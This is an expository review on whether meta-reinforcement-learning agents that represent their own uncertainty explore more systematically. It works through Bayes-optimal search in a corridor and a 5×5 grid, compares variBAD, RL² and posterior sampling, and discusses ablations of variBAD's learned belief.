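# Do agents that model their own uncertainty explore more systematically? Evidence from meta-reinforcement learning

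## Uncertainty, exploration and the agents being compared

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward and a new state. Researchers describe such a problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a rule for rewards. The next state and reward may depend only on the current state and action. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a racing game. The actions are steering, speeding up and braking, the state includes the picture of the track and the car's speed, and the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and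 0 otherwise. A discount factor shrinks later rewards, which gives the agent a reason to reach the goal quickly. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

An agent that does not initially know the transition probabilities or the rewards has to learn them while it acts. At each step it can either try something new (exploration) or take the best option found so far (exploitation), and a good learner has to balance the two.

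Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot cook that must find pots and spices in an unfamiliar kitchen. The task distribution is the set of kitchens the robot might meet, with their probabilities. During meta-training, the robot practises in many kitchens drawn from this distribution while a slow learning algorithm adjusts the weights of its neural network. At test, it enters a new kitchen with those weights fixed, or nearly so, and must learn the layout within a few visits. However, meta-training needs far more data than training on one task, and the agent may fail in a kitchen unlike any in the distribution.

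An episode is one run from the start position to a reset, and a trial is the series of episodes that the agent spends on one task. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trains its agent on the total reward of a whole trial, so later episodes can make up for reward lost by exploring in an early one.

Meta-trained agents handle uncertainty about a task in different ways. Some keep an explicit estimate of what they do not yet know and use it to choose actions. Others have only a memory, or rely on random variation in their actions. Experiments have to test whether the explicit estimate makes exploration more systematic, and Bayesian decision theory provides the standard for judging those experiments.

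### The belief and the Bayes-optimal policy

Suppose an agent starts in cell 0 of a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 4. One of cells 1 to 4 contains a goal, each with probability 1/4, and the agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it enters that cell. The agent's initial belief is (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). If it walks to cell 1 and finds nothing, Bayes' rule updates this to (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

In general the belief is the probability distribution over possible tasks given everything seen so far. With $R$ for the reward rule, $P$ for the transition probabilities and $\tau_{:t}$ for the record of states, actions and rewards up to step $t$, it is

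$$b_t = p(R, P \mid \tau_{:t}).$$

The belief at the start, $b_0$, is the prior, and in meta-reinforcement learning the task distribution plays that part.

The decisive move is to treat the belief as part of the state. The result is a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, whose states are pairs $(s, b)$ of an ordinary state and a belief. Its rewards and transitions are averages over the tasks that the belief still allows. Suppose the possible tasks form a list, and write $b(M)$ for the probability that the belief gives to task $M$, which has rewards $R_M$ and transition probabilities $P_M$. The formulas of Beck and colleagues then become sums, in which a prime marks the next state and the next belief:

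$$R^+(s, b, a) = \sum_M b(M)\,R_M(s, a)$$

$$P^+(s', b' \mid s, b, a) = \sum_M b(M)\,P_M(s' \mid s, a)\;\mathbf{1}\big[\,b' = \text{Bayes}(b;\, s, a, R_M(s, a), s')\,\big]$$

The last factor is 1 if $b'$ is the belief that Bayes' rule yields from $b$ and the latest step (the action, its reward and the new state), and 0 otherwise. If the agent in the corridor steps right from cell 1 with the belief (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3), its expected reward is 1/3. With probability 1/3 the new pair is cell 2 with certainty that the goal is there, and with probability 2/3 it is cell 2 with the belief (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2). Because actions in the enlarged process change the agent's belief as well as its position, a policy that maximises reward in that process accounts for the value of the information an action brings.

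The Bayes-optimal policy is the one that earns the most expected reward in this process over the available time. It reduces uncertainty "only insofar as doing so helps maximise expected return", where return is the total reward (Zintgraf, Schulze and colleagues, 2021, *VariBAD*). The robot cook has no reason to study the decorations on the kitchen wall, however uncertain it may be about them. The Bayes-optimal policy's expected reward is at most that of a policy given the true task at the start, and the gap between the two is the unavoidable loss from not knowing the task.

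When an episode ends, the agent returns to its start position but keeps its belief, because the task is the same. *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) resets the belief only when the true task changes. An agent that has searched half the corridor in one episode can therefore search the other half in the next.

The best action also depends on how much time is left. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.5 on every pull. A second lever gives either 1 on every pull or 0 on every pull, and the chance that it gives 1 is 0.3. With $T$ pulls left, using only the first lever gives a total reward of $0.5T$. Trying the second lever once, and switching to the first if it gives 0, has an expected total reward of $0.3T + 0.7 \times 0.5(T-1)$, or $0.65T - 0.35$. With the same belief about the second lever, it is therefore better not to try it when two pulls are left (0.95 against 1), but better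 to try it when three are left (1.6 against 1.5).

The best way to explore also depends on which rewards count. Beck and colleagues distinguish between problems that ignore rewards from the first few episodes and problems that count rewards at every step. If early rewards are ignored, the robot cook does best to search every drawer before it starts cooking. If every step counts, it may do better to look for utensils while the water boils and accept a worse pan. "Optimal exploration" is therefore defined only for a given task distribution, trial length and choice of which rewards count.

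Exact Bayes-optimal play is feasible only for the smallest problems. Zintgraf and colleagues list three obstacles: designers typically do not know the right mathematical form for the unknown rewards and transitions, updating the belief often takes too much computation, and planning over all possible future beliefs typically does too, even with a correct belief. Every practical agent therefore takes some shortcut, and four kinds of agent take different ones.

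### Four kinds of agent

The simplest way to explore is to vary actions at random. The agent usually takes the action that looks best but occasionally picks another by chance, or it adds noise to each movement. This is usually called *undirected exploration*, a term that *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) takes from Sebastian Thrun's 1992 work and applies to strategies that pick exploratory actions at random, without any knowledge specific to exploration. An early robot simulation by Thrun and Moller, in *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments*, showed how badly it can perform. The robot had to cross a room containing one obstacle, with two equally good paths around it. Random exploration led to 9,993 crashes in 10,000 runs, and the controller trained on that experience found neither path. A robot steered towards regions where its own predictions were poor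 crashed 4,000 times in 15,000 runs and found both. This was one small room, where each crash sent the robot back to the start, but the weakness persists. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) observe that practical deep reinforcement learning still relies on noise drawn afresh at every step, and that the time this takes to find a reward may grow exponentially with the reward's distance.

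In structured exploration, the agent chooses its next action based on what remains unknown, so it does not search places it has already ruled out unless it has a reason.

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling after a 1933 proposal, is a way of using the belief that takes little computation. At the start of each episode the agent draws one possible task from its belief, acts for the whole episode as though that were the true task, and then updates the belief on what happened. Its behaviour varies between episodes while the belief is wide, and varies less as the belief narrows. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved that the expected loss against the best policy grows no faster than the square root of the time played, up to logarithmic factors. They argue for the method on practical grounds, because the agent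 solves only one ordinary decision problem per episode, whereas Bayes-optimal planning must account for all possible tasks and all future beliefs at once. They also note that the method is neither Bayes-optimal nor a direct approximation of Bayes-optimal play.

Posterior sampling falls short because the agent treats a guess as certain for the whole episode, so it never acts purely to learn. In the lever example above, it tries the unknown lever with probability 0.3 on the first pull, whether two pulls remain or a thousand. That probability is too low when a thousand pulls remain, and too high on the last pull if the lever is still untested.

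A memory-only agent omits the belief and learns from reward alone. The main example is RL², designed by Duan and colleagues. It uses a recurrent neural network, which passes a vector called the hidden state from each step to the next. At every step the network receives the current state, the previous action, the reward for that action, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. From these and the old hidden state it computes a new hidden state and a probability for each action. The hidden state carries over between episodes and is reset only when a new task begins. During meta-training, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the reward over the whole trial. At test the weights are fixed, so all learning about the new task takes place in the hidden state. The name RL² refers to this use of a slow learning algorithm to produce a fast one.

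Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, arrived at nearly the same design in the same month. The network's memory is useful because it carries the record of rewards. When the researchers removed the previous reward from the inputs, the network performed at chance level on all their bandit tasks, in which the agent chooses repeatedly among a few options with unknown payoffs.

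RL² has no component designed to represent uncertainty, but it could learn to represent it. Its hidden state summarises the full record of states, actions and rewards, and that record contains everything needed to compute the belief. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) explains that such an agent approximates Bayes-optimal play if its network is expressive enough and its optimiser finds the global optimum. Real training guarantees neither condition. Duan and colleagues tested RL² on random decision problems with ten states and five actions. Over trials of ten episodes, it earned 156.2 on average, against 138.1 for posterior sampling. Over trials of a hundred episodes, it earned 1,913.7 against 1,939.5. They suggest that ten episodes are too few to pin down a whole problem, so it is better to stop exploring early, which RL² can learn to do and posterior sampling cannot. They attribute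 the reversal in long trials to harder optimisation.

A belief-conditioned agent's policy takes the belief as an input. In the main example, variBAD by Zintgraf and colleagues, a recurrent network reads the same kind of record as in RL² and outputs a probability distribution over a short vector representing the task, with a mean and a standard deviation for each entry. Training pushes this distribution to predict the task's rewards and next states. The policy receives the current state, the means and the standard deviations, so it can act differently when the spread is wide. Posterior sampling gives the policy only one draw from the distribution, so the policy can't respond to the spread when it acts. PEARL, a meta-trained version of posterior sampling by Kate Rakelly and co-workers, does this with a learned distribution.

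In design, variBAD is close to a memory-only agent with one more training signal, and Beck and colleagues describe it that way. Their survey gives arguments for and against the extra signal. Recurrent policies are hard to train on reward alone, and a prediction task gives them steadier guidance. However, any training goal other than reward can pull the agent away from maximising reward, and the network may use its capacity on features of the task that no good decision depends on.

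Agents that learn a single task also use uncertainty to guide exploration, mostly through optimism bonuses, which raise the estimated value of poorly known states and actions. The algorithm of Diaz-Bone and colleagues is one example.

### The corridor, worked through

The corridor is small enough that we can compare three ways of searching by hand. Each episode lasts four steps, and then the agent returns to cell 0.

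An agent that walks right at every step passes through cells 1, 2, 3 and 4 and finds the goal in the first episode, wherever it is.

Posterior sampling draws a cell from its belief, walks there and stays until the episode ends. If it draws cell 3 it also crosses cells 1 and 2, so it finds the goal whenever the goal is at or before the drawn cell. There are 16 equally likely combinations of goal and draw. A draw of cell 1 succeeds for one goal position, cell 2 for two, cell 3 for three and cell 4 for four, which makes 10 successes in 16. After a failure at cell 2, say, the belief is (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2), and the next draw comes from cells 3 and 4 only. Write $E_n$ for the expected number of episodes when $n$ cells at the far end remain possible. Then $E_1 = 1$ and

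$$E_n = 1 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} k\,E_k,$$

which gives 1.25 for two cells, about 1.39 for three and about 1.48 for four. In the worst case the agent draws 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn and needs four episodes.

A random walker moves left or right with equal probability and stays put when it hits the wall at 0. Of the 16 possible sequences of four moves, 15 reach cell 1, 8 reach cell 2, 3 reach cell 3 and 1 reaches cell 4. The walker's chance of reaching the goal in an episode, averaged over the four goal positions, is 27/64. Because it learns nothing between episodes, it needs 16 episodes on average to reach a goal in cell 4, and the mean over all four positions is 6.1.

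| Way of searching | Chance of success in the first episode | Average number of episodes needed | Average number of cells 1–4 reached in the first episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk right | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Posterior sampling | 10/16 ≈ 0.63 | 1.48 | 2.5 |
| Random walk | 27/64 ≈ 0.42 | 6.1 | 1.69 |

Posterior sampling never draws a cell it has ruled out, and in that sense it is far more orderly than the random walk. But it still wastes steps. If it draws cell 2 and finds nothing, it stays there for two steps even though it could reach cells 3 and 4. Beck and colleagues describe the same fault using the example of a cook looking for a stove along a curved counter. The optimal cook searches along the counter, while the posterior-sampling cook walks to one unchecked spot per episode.

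However, the best searcher in the table has no belief and no memory. It follows a fixed rule, "always walk right", which meta-training could produce in an agent that represents nothing about the goal. A perfect sweep is therefore weak evidence of a belief. Memory matters if the agent instead starts in the middle of the corridor, with two cells on each side, and each episode lasts two steps. The best plan is then to search one side in the first episode and the other in the second, which finds the goal in 1.5 episodes on average. An agent that forgets everything at the reset can do no better than pick a side at random each time, which takes 2 episodes on average. Testing for beliefs requires a task like this, in which the best action depends on what the agent has already seen.

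### Measuring structure

Experimenters judge exploration by several measures, and each can mislead when it stands alone.

Return is the most common measure, and it is most informative next to the return of the Bayes-optimal policy. Many studies instead report regret, the reward lost relative to an agent that knows the best action from the start. Wang and colleagues compute it for bandits by summing, over all steps, the difference between the average payoffs of the best option and the chosen option. Even a Bayes-optimal agent has positive regret, because it must use some pulls to learn which option is best, so a regret figure needs the Bayes-optimal figure for comparison. Return also depends on abilities other than exploration. A simulated robot may find the target quickly but earn little because it runs badly.

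Counts of revisited cells measure the search more directly. A revisit is wasteful only if the agent could have reached an unsearched cell at the time. In the corridor, every agent has to cross cell 1 again after a reset, so that revisit should not count against it.

When the goal is equally likely to be anywhere, coverage, the share of places visited, equals the chance of having found the goal, as the table shows (2.5 of 4 cells is 10/16). Once the agent has found the goal, though, the Bayes-optimal policy stops exploring, so further growth in coverage is a fault. Coverage is therefore a suitable measure before the first success or in tests without reward, such as the empty maze in which Diaz-Bone and colleagues track how much of the space their agent reaches.

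Overlap between episodes indicates whether an agent carries information across a reset. An agent that takes the same route twice without success either has forgotten the first attempt or cannot use it. Low overlap can also come from noise, so it should be compared with the overlap of a random agent.

The most direct measure is how uncertainty affects choice when expected value is equal. For example, an agent may know from long experience that one lever pays 0.5 on average, while another lever's average payoff is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Both have an expected payoff of 0.5. With one pull left, the Bayes-optimal agent is indifferent. With more, it picks the unknown lever first, since a good result can guide later pulls. A greedy agent that sometimes acts at random has no reason to prefer either lever. Posterior sampling is also equally likely to pick either one first, because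 the unknown lever has a one-half chance of being better. A preference for the unknown lever that is stronger when more pulls remain is therefore a sign of planned information-gathering, since neither noise nor posterior sampling would produce it.

### Three questions in one

There are three questions within the question of whether agents that model their own uncertainty explore more systematically, and an experiment may answer one without answering the others.

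The cleanest test of whether an agent's belief changes its exploration is to alter or withhold the belief and keep everything else the same. Comparing two separately trained agents is a weaker test, because the belief-conditioned agent usually also has an extra training signal and a different network, and either could explain a better score.

An agent may not need an explicit belief, because the hidden state of a memory-only agent such as RL² could contain all the information in variBAD's means and standard deviations. If RL² matches variBAD on the same tasks with a fair amount of training, the explicit belief was at most a convenience. If RL² falls short, the cause could be the network's capacity or the difficulty of training it, which call for different remedies.

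An explicit belief is easier for an observer to read than a hidden state, because its designers know where to look. variBAD, for example, has a decoder that turns its belief distribution into predicted rewards, while the hidden state of RL² is a list of unlabelled numbers. Good behaviour alone does not let an observer identify the belief either, as a recent study of transformers shows. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) examined the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, a network that learns from many bandit tasks to predict the best action from a record of play. In theory, this network performs posterior sampling under ideal assumptions, such as unlimited training data. Chen and colleagues tested trained networks against two conditions that every posterior sampler meets.

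One condition is that reordering the evidence must not change the action probabilities. In a simple bandit, the belief depends only on how often the agent chose each option and on the total reward from it, so a reordered record with the same totals must give the same probabilities. The other condition applies when the network continues the record with its own predicted actions and rewards. Its action probabilities, averaged over many such continuations, must equal its present ones, because an agent with a coherent belief cannot expect its own predictions to shift that belief in a particular direction. The original network does not predict rewards, so the team built two variants that do.

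In every bandit setting, all the networks failed the rearrangement test and both variants failed the self-generation test, even where their results closely tracked those of Thompson sampling. Networks forced to ignore the order of the record still failed. The rearrangement failure is also evidence against Bayes-optimal play, since a Bayes-optimal policy depends on the past only through the belief and the time left. The self-generation failure is not, because a Bayes-optimal agent may well expect to act differently once it has explored. The result does not directly apply to RL², which learns from reward, because these networks learned by imitation, from labels that give the best action or from records of expert play. Still, it shows that scoring close to Thompson sampling does not prove that an agent acts on a belief.

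## Searching a small grid for a hidden goal

The two-dimensional counterpart of the corridor is a grid of 25 cells with a goal hidden in one of them. The grid is small enough to write out the Bayes-optimal route by hand, which gives an exact standard for judging learned agents. Zintgraf and colleagues used this grid to compare variBAD's exploration with that of three hand-coded agents and RL².

### How variBAD forms its belief

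variBAD has three neural networks. The encoder turns the agent's experience into a belief, the decoder tests that belief against what happened, and the policy chooses actions.

After every step of the trial, the recurrent encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each entry of $m$, the short vector that represents the task. These define a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, $q(m \mid \tau_{:t})$, which is the agent's belief about the task. In the grid, $m$ has five entries, so the belief consists of ten numbers. A short vector can be enough because the tasks in one distribution usually differ in only a few ways, even if describing the full rules of each task would take millions of parameters. In the grid, tasks differ only in the position of the goal.

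The entries of $m$ get their meaning only from the decoder, which takes a value of $m$ drawn from the belief and predicts the rewards and next states of the whole trial. In the grid, moves have the same effect in every task, so the decoder predicts only rewards. In the 2020 conference version of the work, Zintgraf and colleagues give it 25 outputs, one per cell, each giving the probability that the cell holds the reward. An observer can therefore display the belief as a map of the grid.

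The decoder has to predict future rewards as well as past ones. At step 10, the encoder has read only ten steps, but the decoder must predict the rewards at all 60 steps of the trial. The training program has already recorded these rewards because the trial is over. Predicting past rewards requires the belief to retain which cells were empty, and predicting future rewards requires it to represent where the goal could still be.

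Ideally, training would maximise $\log p(\tau)$, the log probability that the decoder gives to the whole record. This requires an average over every possible $m$, which is too expensive to compute. However, for any distribution $q$,

$$\log p(\tau) = \log \mathbb{E}_{m \sim q}\left[\frac{p(\tau \mid m)\,p(m)}{q(m)}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim q}\big[\log p(\tau \mid m)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(m)\big),$$

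because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, and training raises it instead. Its first term is high when the decoder predicts well. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the belief has moved from the prior $p(m)$, and is zero when the two are the same.

variBAD uses the belief from the previous step as the prior, starting from a standard normal distribution. With $H^+$ for the number of steps in a trial, the bound at step $t$ is

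$$\mathrm{ELBO}_t = \mathbb{E}_{q(m \mid \tau_{:t})}\big[\log p(\tau_{:H^+} \mid m)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(m \mid \tau_{:t}) \,\|\, q(m \mid \tau_{:t-1})\big).$$

This resembles Bayes' rule, in which each posterior becomes the prior for the next observation. A small calculation shows what the choice does. If the mean of one entry stays the same while its standard deviation falls from $\sigma_0$ to $\sigma_1$, the divergence is

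$$\ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1} + \frac{\sigma_1^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

Suppose the agent finds the goal and the standard deviation drops from 1 to 0.1. The divergence is then 1.81, and variBAD adds this penalty only once because it compares each new belief with the previous one. If the prior were a standard normal distribution at every step, the penalty of 1.81 would apply again at each later step while the agent remained certain.

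The policy acts on the current state, the means and the variances, and the full objective adds its expected return to the sum of these bounds:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{M}\Big[J + \lambda \sum_{t=0}^{H^+} \mathrm{ELBO}_t\Big],$$

where $M$ is a task from the distribution, $J$ is the expected return and $\lambda$ sets the weight of prediction against reward. In practice Zintgraf and colleagues train the two parts in alternation. The reward signal adjusts the policy but stops at the policy's inputs, so it never changes the encoder. They do this because it makes training faster and avoids having to balance the two goals. The follow-up algorithm in *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) keeps the same separation. As a result, the belief holds whatever helps to predict rewards, whether or not it helps to earn them. In the grid this makes little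 difference, because the goal's position is the only thing worth knowing for either purpose.

The agent does not use the decoder at test time. After each step, the encoder updates the ten numbers, and the policy uses them and the agent's position to choose the next action.

The network can store uncertainty about the goal in both the means and the variances, because the decoder outputs a probability for each cell. For example, a single value of $m$ can represent the goal being in one of seven particular cells, each equally likely. The variances therefore don't directly measure how uncertain the agent is.

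### The grid and the best way to search it

The agent starts in the bottom left corner and can move up, right, down or left, or stay still. The goal cell is drawn uniformly at random from all cells except those around the start, and stays the same for the whole trial. An episode lasts 15 steps, after which the agent returns to the corner. Each step that ends on the goal, including steps spent waiting there, earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns a reward of −0.1. Zintgraf and colleagues trained the agents to maximise reward over four episodes, or 60 steps. (The main text of the conference version misprints this total as 45, but its appendix has the correct 60.) They trained each learned agent with 20 different random seeds.

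An agent that knows the goal's position from the beginning gets the best possible score by walking straight there. If the goal is $d$ steps away, the agent loses 0.1 on each of the first $d-1$ steps and earns 1 on each of the remaining $16-d$, for a total of $16.1 - 1.1d$. If the excluded cells are the start and the three cells that touch it, 21 candidates remain, at an average distance of 96/21, or about 4.57. The agent then averages 11.07 per episode.

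No candidate lies within one step of the start, so an agent without that information can at best enter a new candidate on each of steps 2 to 15, checking 14 of the 21 in the first episode. With cells written as (column, row) and the start at (1, 1), one such route runs right along the bottom row to (5, 1), up to (5, 2), left to (3, 2), up to (3, 3), right to (5, 3), up to (5, 4), left to (2, 4) and down to (2, 3). This route's expected return in the first episode is exactly 4.0.

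This route also leaves seven unchecked candidates that are easy to search, the top three cells of the left edge and the rest of the top edge. In the second episode the agent walks up the left edge and then right along the top, reaching each one by a shortest path. It therefore earns as much as the fully informed agent from the second episode onwards. No agent can do better in any episode, so this play is Bayes-optimal. Its expected total over four episodes is 37.2.

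### When each agent reached the optimum

The hand-coded Bayes-optimal agent of Zintgraf and colleagues also matched the fully informed agent from the second episode. The other agents took longer:

| Agent | Episode from which its average return matches the fully informed agent's |
|---|---|
| Fully informed, hand-coded | 1 |
| Bayes-optimal, hand-coded | 2 |
| variBAD, average of 20 seeds | 3 |
| Posterior sampling, hand-coded | 6 |

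Both hand-coded searchers keep the same exact belief, which gives equal probability to every unchecked candidate and zero to the rest, so the gap between them comes entirely from how they use it. The posterior sampler draws one candidate and walks straight to it. A shortest route to a cell $d$ steps away passes at most $d-1$ candidates, counting the target, so the first trip checks at most 3.6 on average. The Bayes-optimal agent plans a route that accounts for all the candidates and checks 14 before the first reset. On later trips the sampler also walks back through cells it has already ruled out.

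variBAD's search resembles the Bayes-optimal one. Zintgraf and colleagues switched off random action choice for the test they illustrate, so noise can't account for the route. They show one trial in which the agent moves through unvisited cells over three episodes until it finds the goal. The decoder's map gives no chance of reward to visited cells and a positive chance to unvisited ones, and it settles on the right cell once the agent has been there. At that point the variances drop close to zero and the means stop moving.

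This trial is only an illustration. The caption calls it hand-picked but representative. The grid results do not count revisited cells or cells checked per episode, so they do not show how typical it is. The map's probabilities are generally somewhat higher than those of the exact belief, which would start at 1/21 per candidate and rise to 1/7 once 14 have been found empty. The variances also rose a little before the agent found the goal, although the true uncertainty was falling. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest this may be because the standard normal starting distribution does not suit the task. Another possible reason is that the network stored part of its uncertainty in the means.

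### RL² on the same grid

In an appendix, Zintgraf and colleagues report that variBAD and RL² both came close to the Bayes-optimal return, but that variBAD learned the exact Bayes-optimal solution in 4 of 20 seeds and RL² in none. The other runs were suboptimal in the second episode because the cells still to be searched did not all lie on one shortest path from the start.

Such an error hardly changes the score. Suppose an agent follows the route above for 14 steps and then moves up from (2, 4) to (2, 5), instead of down to (2, 3). It has still checked 14 candidates, so its first episode is as good as before. But now (2, 3) is unchecked, and no shortest path passes through all seven remaining cells. The best second route reaches five of them two steps late. Each late step lowers the score by 1.1 if the goal is in the cell reached late, which has probability 1/21, so the ten late steps lower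 the average score by 0.52, or 1.4% of the total of 37.2. The difference would be barely visible in a curve averaged over 20 seeds.

Training gave the agents little incentive to correct the error. The grid experiments used a discount factor of 0.95, so a reward 20 steps into the trial counted for about 36% of an immediate one. The wrong last move therefore lowers the discounted return, which training maximised, by only about 0.18. An agent may search well within each episode and still plan poorly across the reset, and planning across the reset is what distinguishes the exact solution here.

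Four of the 20 variBAD runs found the exact solution, compared with none of the 20 runs of the other method. This is weak evidence that variBAD plans better. If the two methods were equally likely to find the exact solution, four successes in 40 runs would all be variBAD's about 5% of the time, and would all belong to one method or the other about 11% of the time. The other 16 variBAD runs did not find the exact solution, even though they had an explicit belief.

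Zintgraf and colleagues trained both agents on four episodes but tested them on six, without resetting their memory. The difference between the agents became clearer after the fourth episode, when RL²'s return fell again while variBAD's held steady. They attribute the fall to instability in RL²'s hidden state, which has 128 numbers. Once variBAD has found the goal, its belief stays narrow and does not change with further data.

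The training signals may explain this. variBAD's decoder is trained to make the same prediction at every step after the discovery, so the encoder learns to keep its output constant. RL² is trained only on reward, which requires correct actions up to step 60 but doesn't otherwise constrain its hidden state. Either way, the drop reflects how well the agent retains the goal's position in episodes five and six, long after a good searcher has finished exploring. The conference version reports a similar drop for RL² in a running task and acknowledges that implementation details might have caused it.

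### Whether modelling uncertainty made the difference

Since variBAD is close to RL² with one more training signal, a comparison of the two could in principle isolate the effect of the explicit belief. The agents that Zintgraf and colleagues actually compared differed in several other ways:

| | variBAD | RL² |
|---|---|---|
| What trains the memory | Predicting rewards over the whole trial | Total reward |
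| Data that trains the memory | A large store of past trials | Only the latest trials |
| Size of the recurrent network | 64 units | 128 units |
| What the action-choosing layers receive | Current state, 5 means and 5 variances | The output of the recurrent network |

Any of these could have produced the small gap in the grid. For example, variBAD's steadiness in the fifth and sixth episodes may come from its prediction loss, and a network with the same loss but no variances might be just as steady.

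The difference in the last row of the table matters. In RL², the agent's current position reaches the action-choosing layers only through the memory, which must therefore track the position as well as the task. variBAD gives its policy the position directly. In *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL*, Beck, Xiong and colleagues (2023) tested the effect on the same 5×5 grid, with the same rewards and four episodes of 15 steps. They gave the state as a second input to the policy of a memory-only agent trained purely on reward. This change alone made the agent perform well on the grid.

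A larger change improved the memory-only agent further. At every step, its memory generated the policy's weights through a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. This agent had no decoder, no variances and no prediction loss, yet it learned faster and reached a higher final return than every agent built to infer the task, including variBAD with a hypernetwork. The result held on two variants of the grid. In one, the agent could see the goal at the first step of each episode, which the designers expected to favour agents that train their memory to identify the task. Adding a task-prediction loss to the memory-only agents lowered their return.

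These results use three seeds per agent, with the best of five learning rates for each, and the error bars show only 68% confidence intervals. They measure return, which gives little information about the agents' routes, as the calculation above shows. But Beck and colleagues gave every method the same number of tuning runs, which makes their comparison fairer than most. On this grid, an agent does not need an explicit belief to search well, and some of a plain RL² agent's shortfall comes from how it receives the state.

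Results for RL² on grids also depend heavily on tuning. de Vries and colleagues compared their belief-based planner with RL² on a grid world with unknown rewards, over 30 seeds. Their agent improved when it simulated more possible futures before each move, and by the fifth and sixth episodes it spent most of its time at the goal. RL² did not learn at all. They write that poor tuning may be the reason, which is plausible because Zintgraf and colleagues got near-optimal results from RL² on a similar problem. Since the RL² baseline failed to train, the comparison provides no evidence about whether a memory-only agent could have learned to search.

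Hoppmann and Scholz read the grid results as showing that variBAD earned about twice as much reward as RL² over the first five million training steps, and infer that it learns from data twice as efficiently. The inference is loose, because earning twice the reward after a given amount of training does not imply needing half the training to earn the same reward. The faster start is a real advantage, and it fits the idea that prediction gives a recurrent network a steadier training signal than reward does. But the two agents ended up exploring almost equally well, so the advantage is in how easily variBAD learned to explore.

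Another weakness of the grid is that good scores on it cannot show that an agent responds to how uncertain it is. Until it finds the goal, the Bayes-optimal agent follows a fixed route of 15 steps in the first episode and 8 in the second. Every observation on the way is the same, an empty cell and a reward of −0.1, so the agent can follow the route by counting steps. After that it only needs to remember where the goal was. All unchecked candidates are equally likely, so it never has to weigh a probable cell nearby against a less probable one far away. An agent could therefore play perfectly with only a step counter and a memory for one position, which explains why RL² did so well.

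*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that memory-only agents may struggle when exploration takes a long time and looks quite different from the behaviour that earns reward afterwards. Neither condition holds in the grid, where the search is over within two episodes and both searching and earning reward consist of walking to a cell. Hoppmann and Scholz call variBAD's exploration on the grid almost Bayes-optimal, but add that nobody has shown the same on more sophisticated task distributions.

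### Information without reward: a ring with a cue

On the grid, the agent becomes certain about the goal when it first earns the reward, so either the information or the reward could cause variBAD's variances to collapse there. *Monitoring Information States of a Meta Reinforcement Learning Agent during Environment Navigation* (Corrado, 2023), a master's thesis from Radboud University, separates these two causes by training variBAD on a ring of 18 cells. One fixed cell holds a cue that reveals where the goal is. The agent can read the cue only when standing on that cell, and the cue gives no reward. Rewards are the same as on the grid, except that the agent must stay on the goal for a step to receive one. Each of the four episodes lasts 30 steps.

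In the main version, the goal could be in any of the 18 cells. Corrado shows one trial in which the decoder's map was spread evenly over the ring until the agent reached the cue at step 15. The map then concentrated on the true goal, and the variances fell close to zero. So in this trial the belief responded to information that carried no reward, as an exact belief would.

The evidence that the agent sought the cue is weaker. Corrado found that the average number of cue visits fell early in training and then rose, and takes the rise as a sign that the agent had learned what the cue was for. But the agent could only move forward or stay, and an episode is longer than one lap of the ring, so an agent that keeps walking passes the cue whether or not it uses it. Visits would therefore also rise if the agent merely learned to stop less often on empty cells. Corrado notes that the count also depends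 on the layout, because an agent that starts before the cue must pass it in every episode, and one whose goal lies on the cue stays there and inflates the average.

A simpler version, with only two possible goal cells, shows more clearly how the agent chooses. When it started past the cue, it didn't go round to read it. It went to the first possible goal, stayed if that cell had the reward, and otherwise went on to the second. When it started before the cue, it passed the cue and went straight to the right cell. Checking a cell takes fewer steps than going almost a full lap to reach the cue, so ignoring the cue was sensible. One would expect this behaviour from an agent that gathers information only when doing so is worthwhile, but the thesis illustrates it with example trials and has no RL² agent or other comparison to show whether a memory-only agent would act differently.

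## Changing or supplying the agent's belief

Changing only an agent's belief is a cleaner test than comparing variBAD with RL². Some researchers have damaged variBAD's learned belief, and others have given agents a better belief than they could form alone.

### Damaging variBAD's belief

Zintgraf and colleagues altered parts of variBAD's method and retrained it on three tasks. The first was the 5×5 grid, with 15 seeds per variant. In AntGoal (5 seeds), a simulated four-legged robot walks to an unknown position, and it needs little searching because its reward is informative at every step. In PointRobot (20 seeds), the agent is a point that must find a goal on a semicircle and receives reward only close to it. They report returns as learning curves and show pictures of the belief only for the grid.

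| Change to variBAD | Return | Belief in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder predicts only past steps | Lower | Low chance of reward everywhere until the agent finds the goal |
| Decoder predicts only the next step | Lower | Low but non-zero chances of reward |
| Decoder predicts only future steps | Good | Sensible for unsearched cells, wrong for some searched ones |
| Prior is a standard normal at every step | Good on the grid and AntGoal, much worse on PointRobot | Variance rises sharply after the agent finds the goal |
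| No KL term | Slightly lower | Variance collapses |
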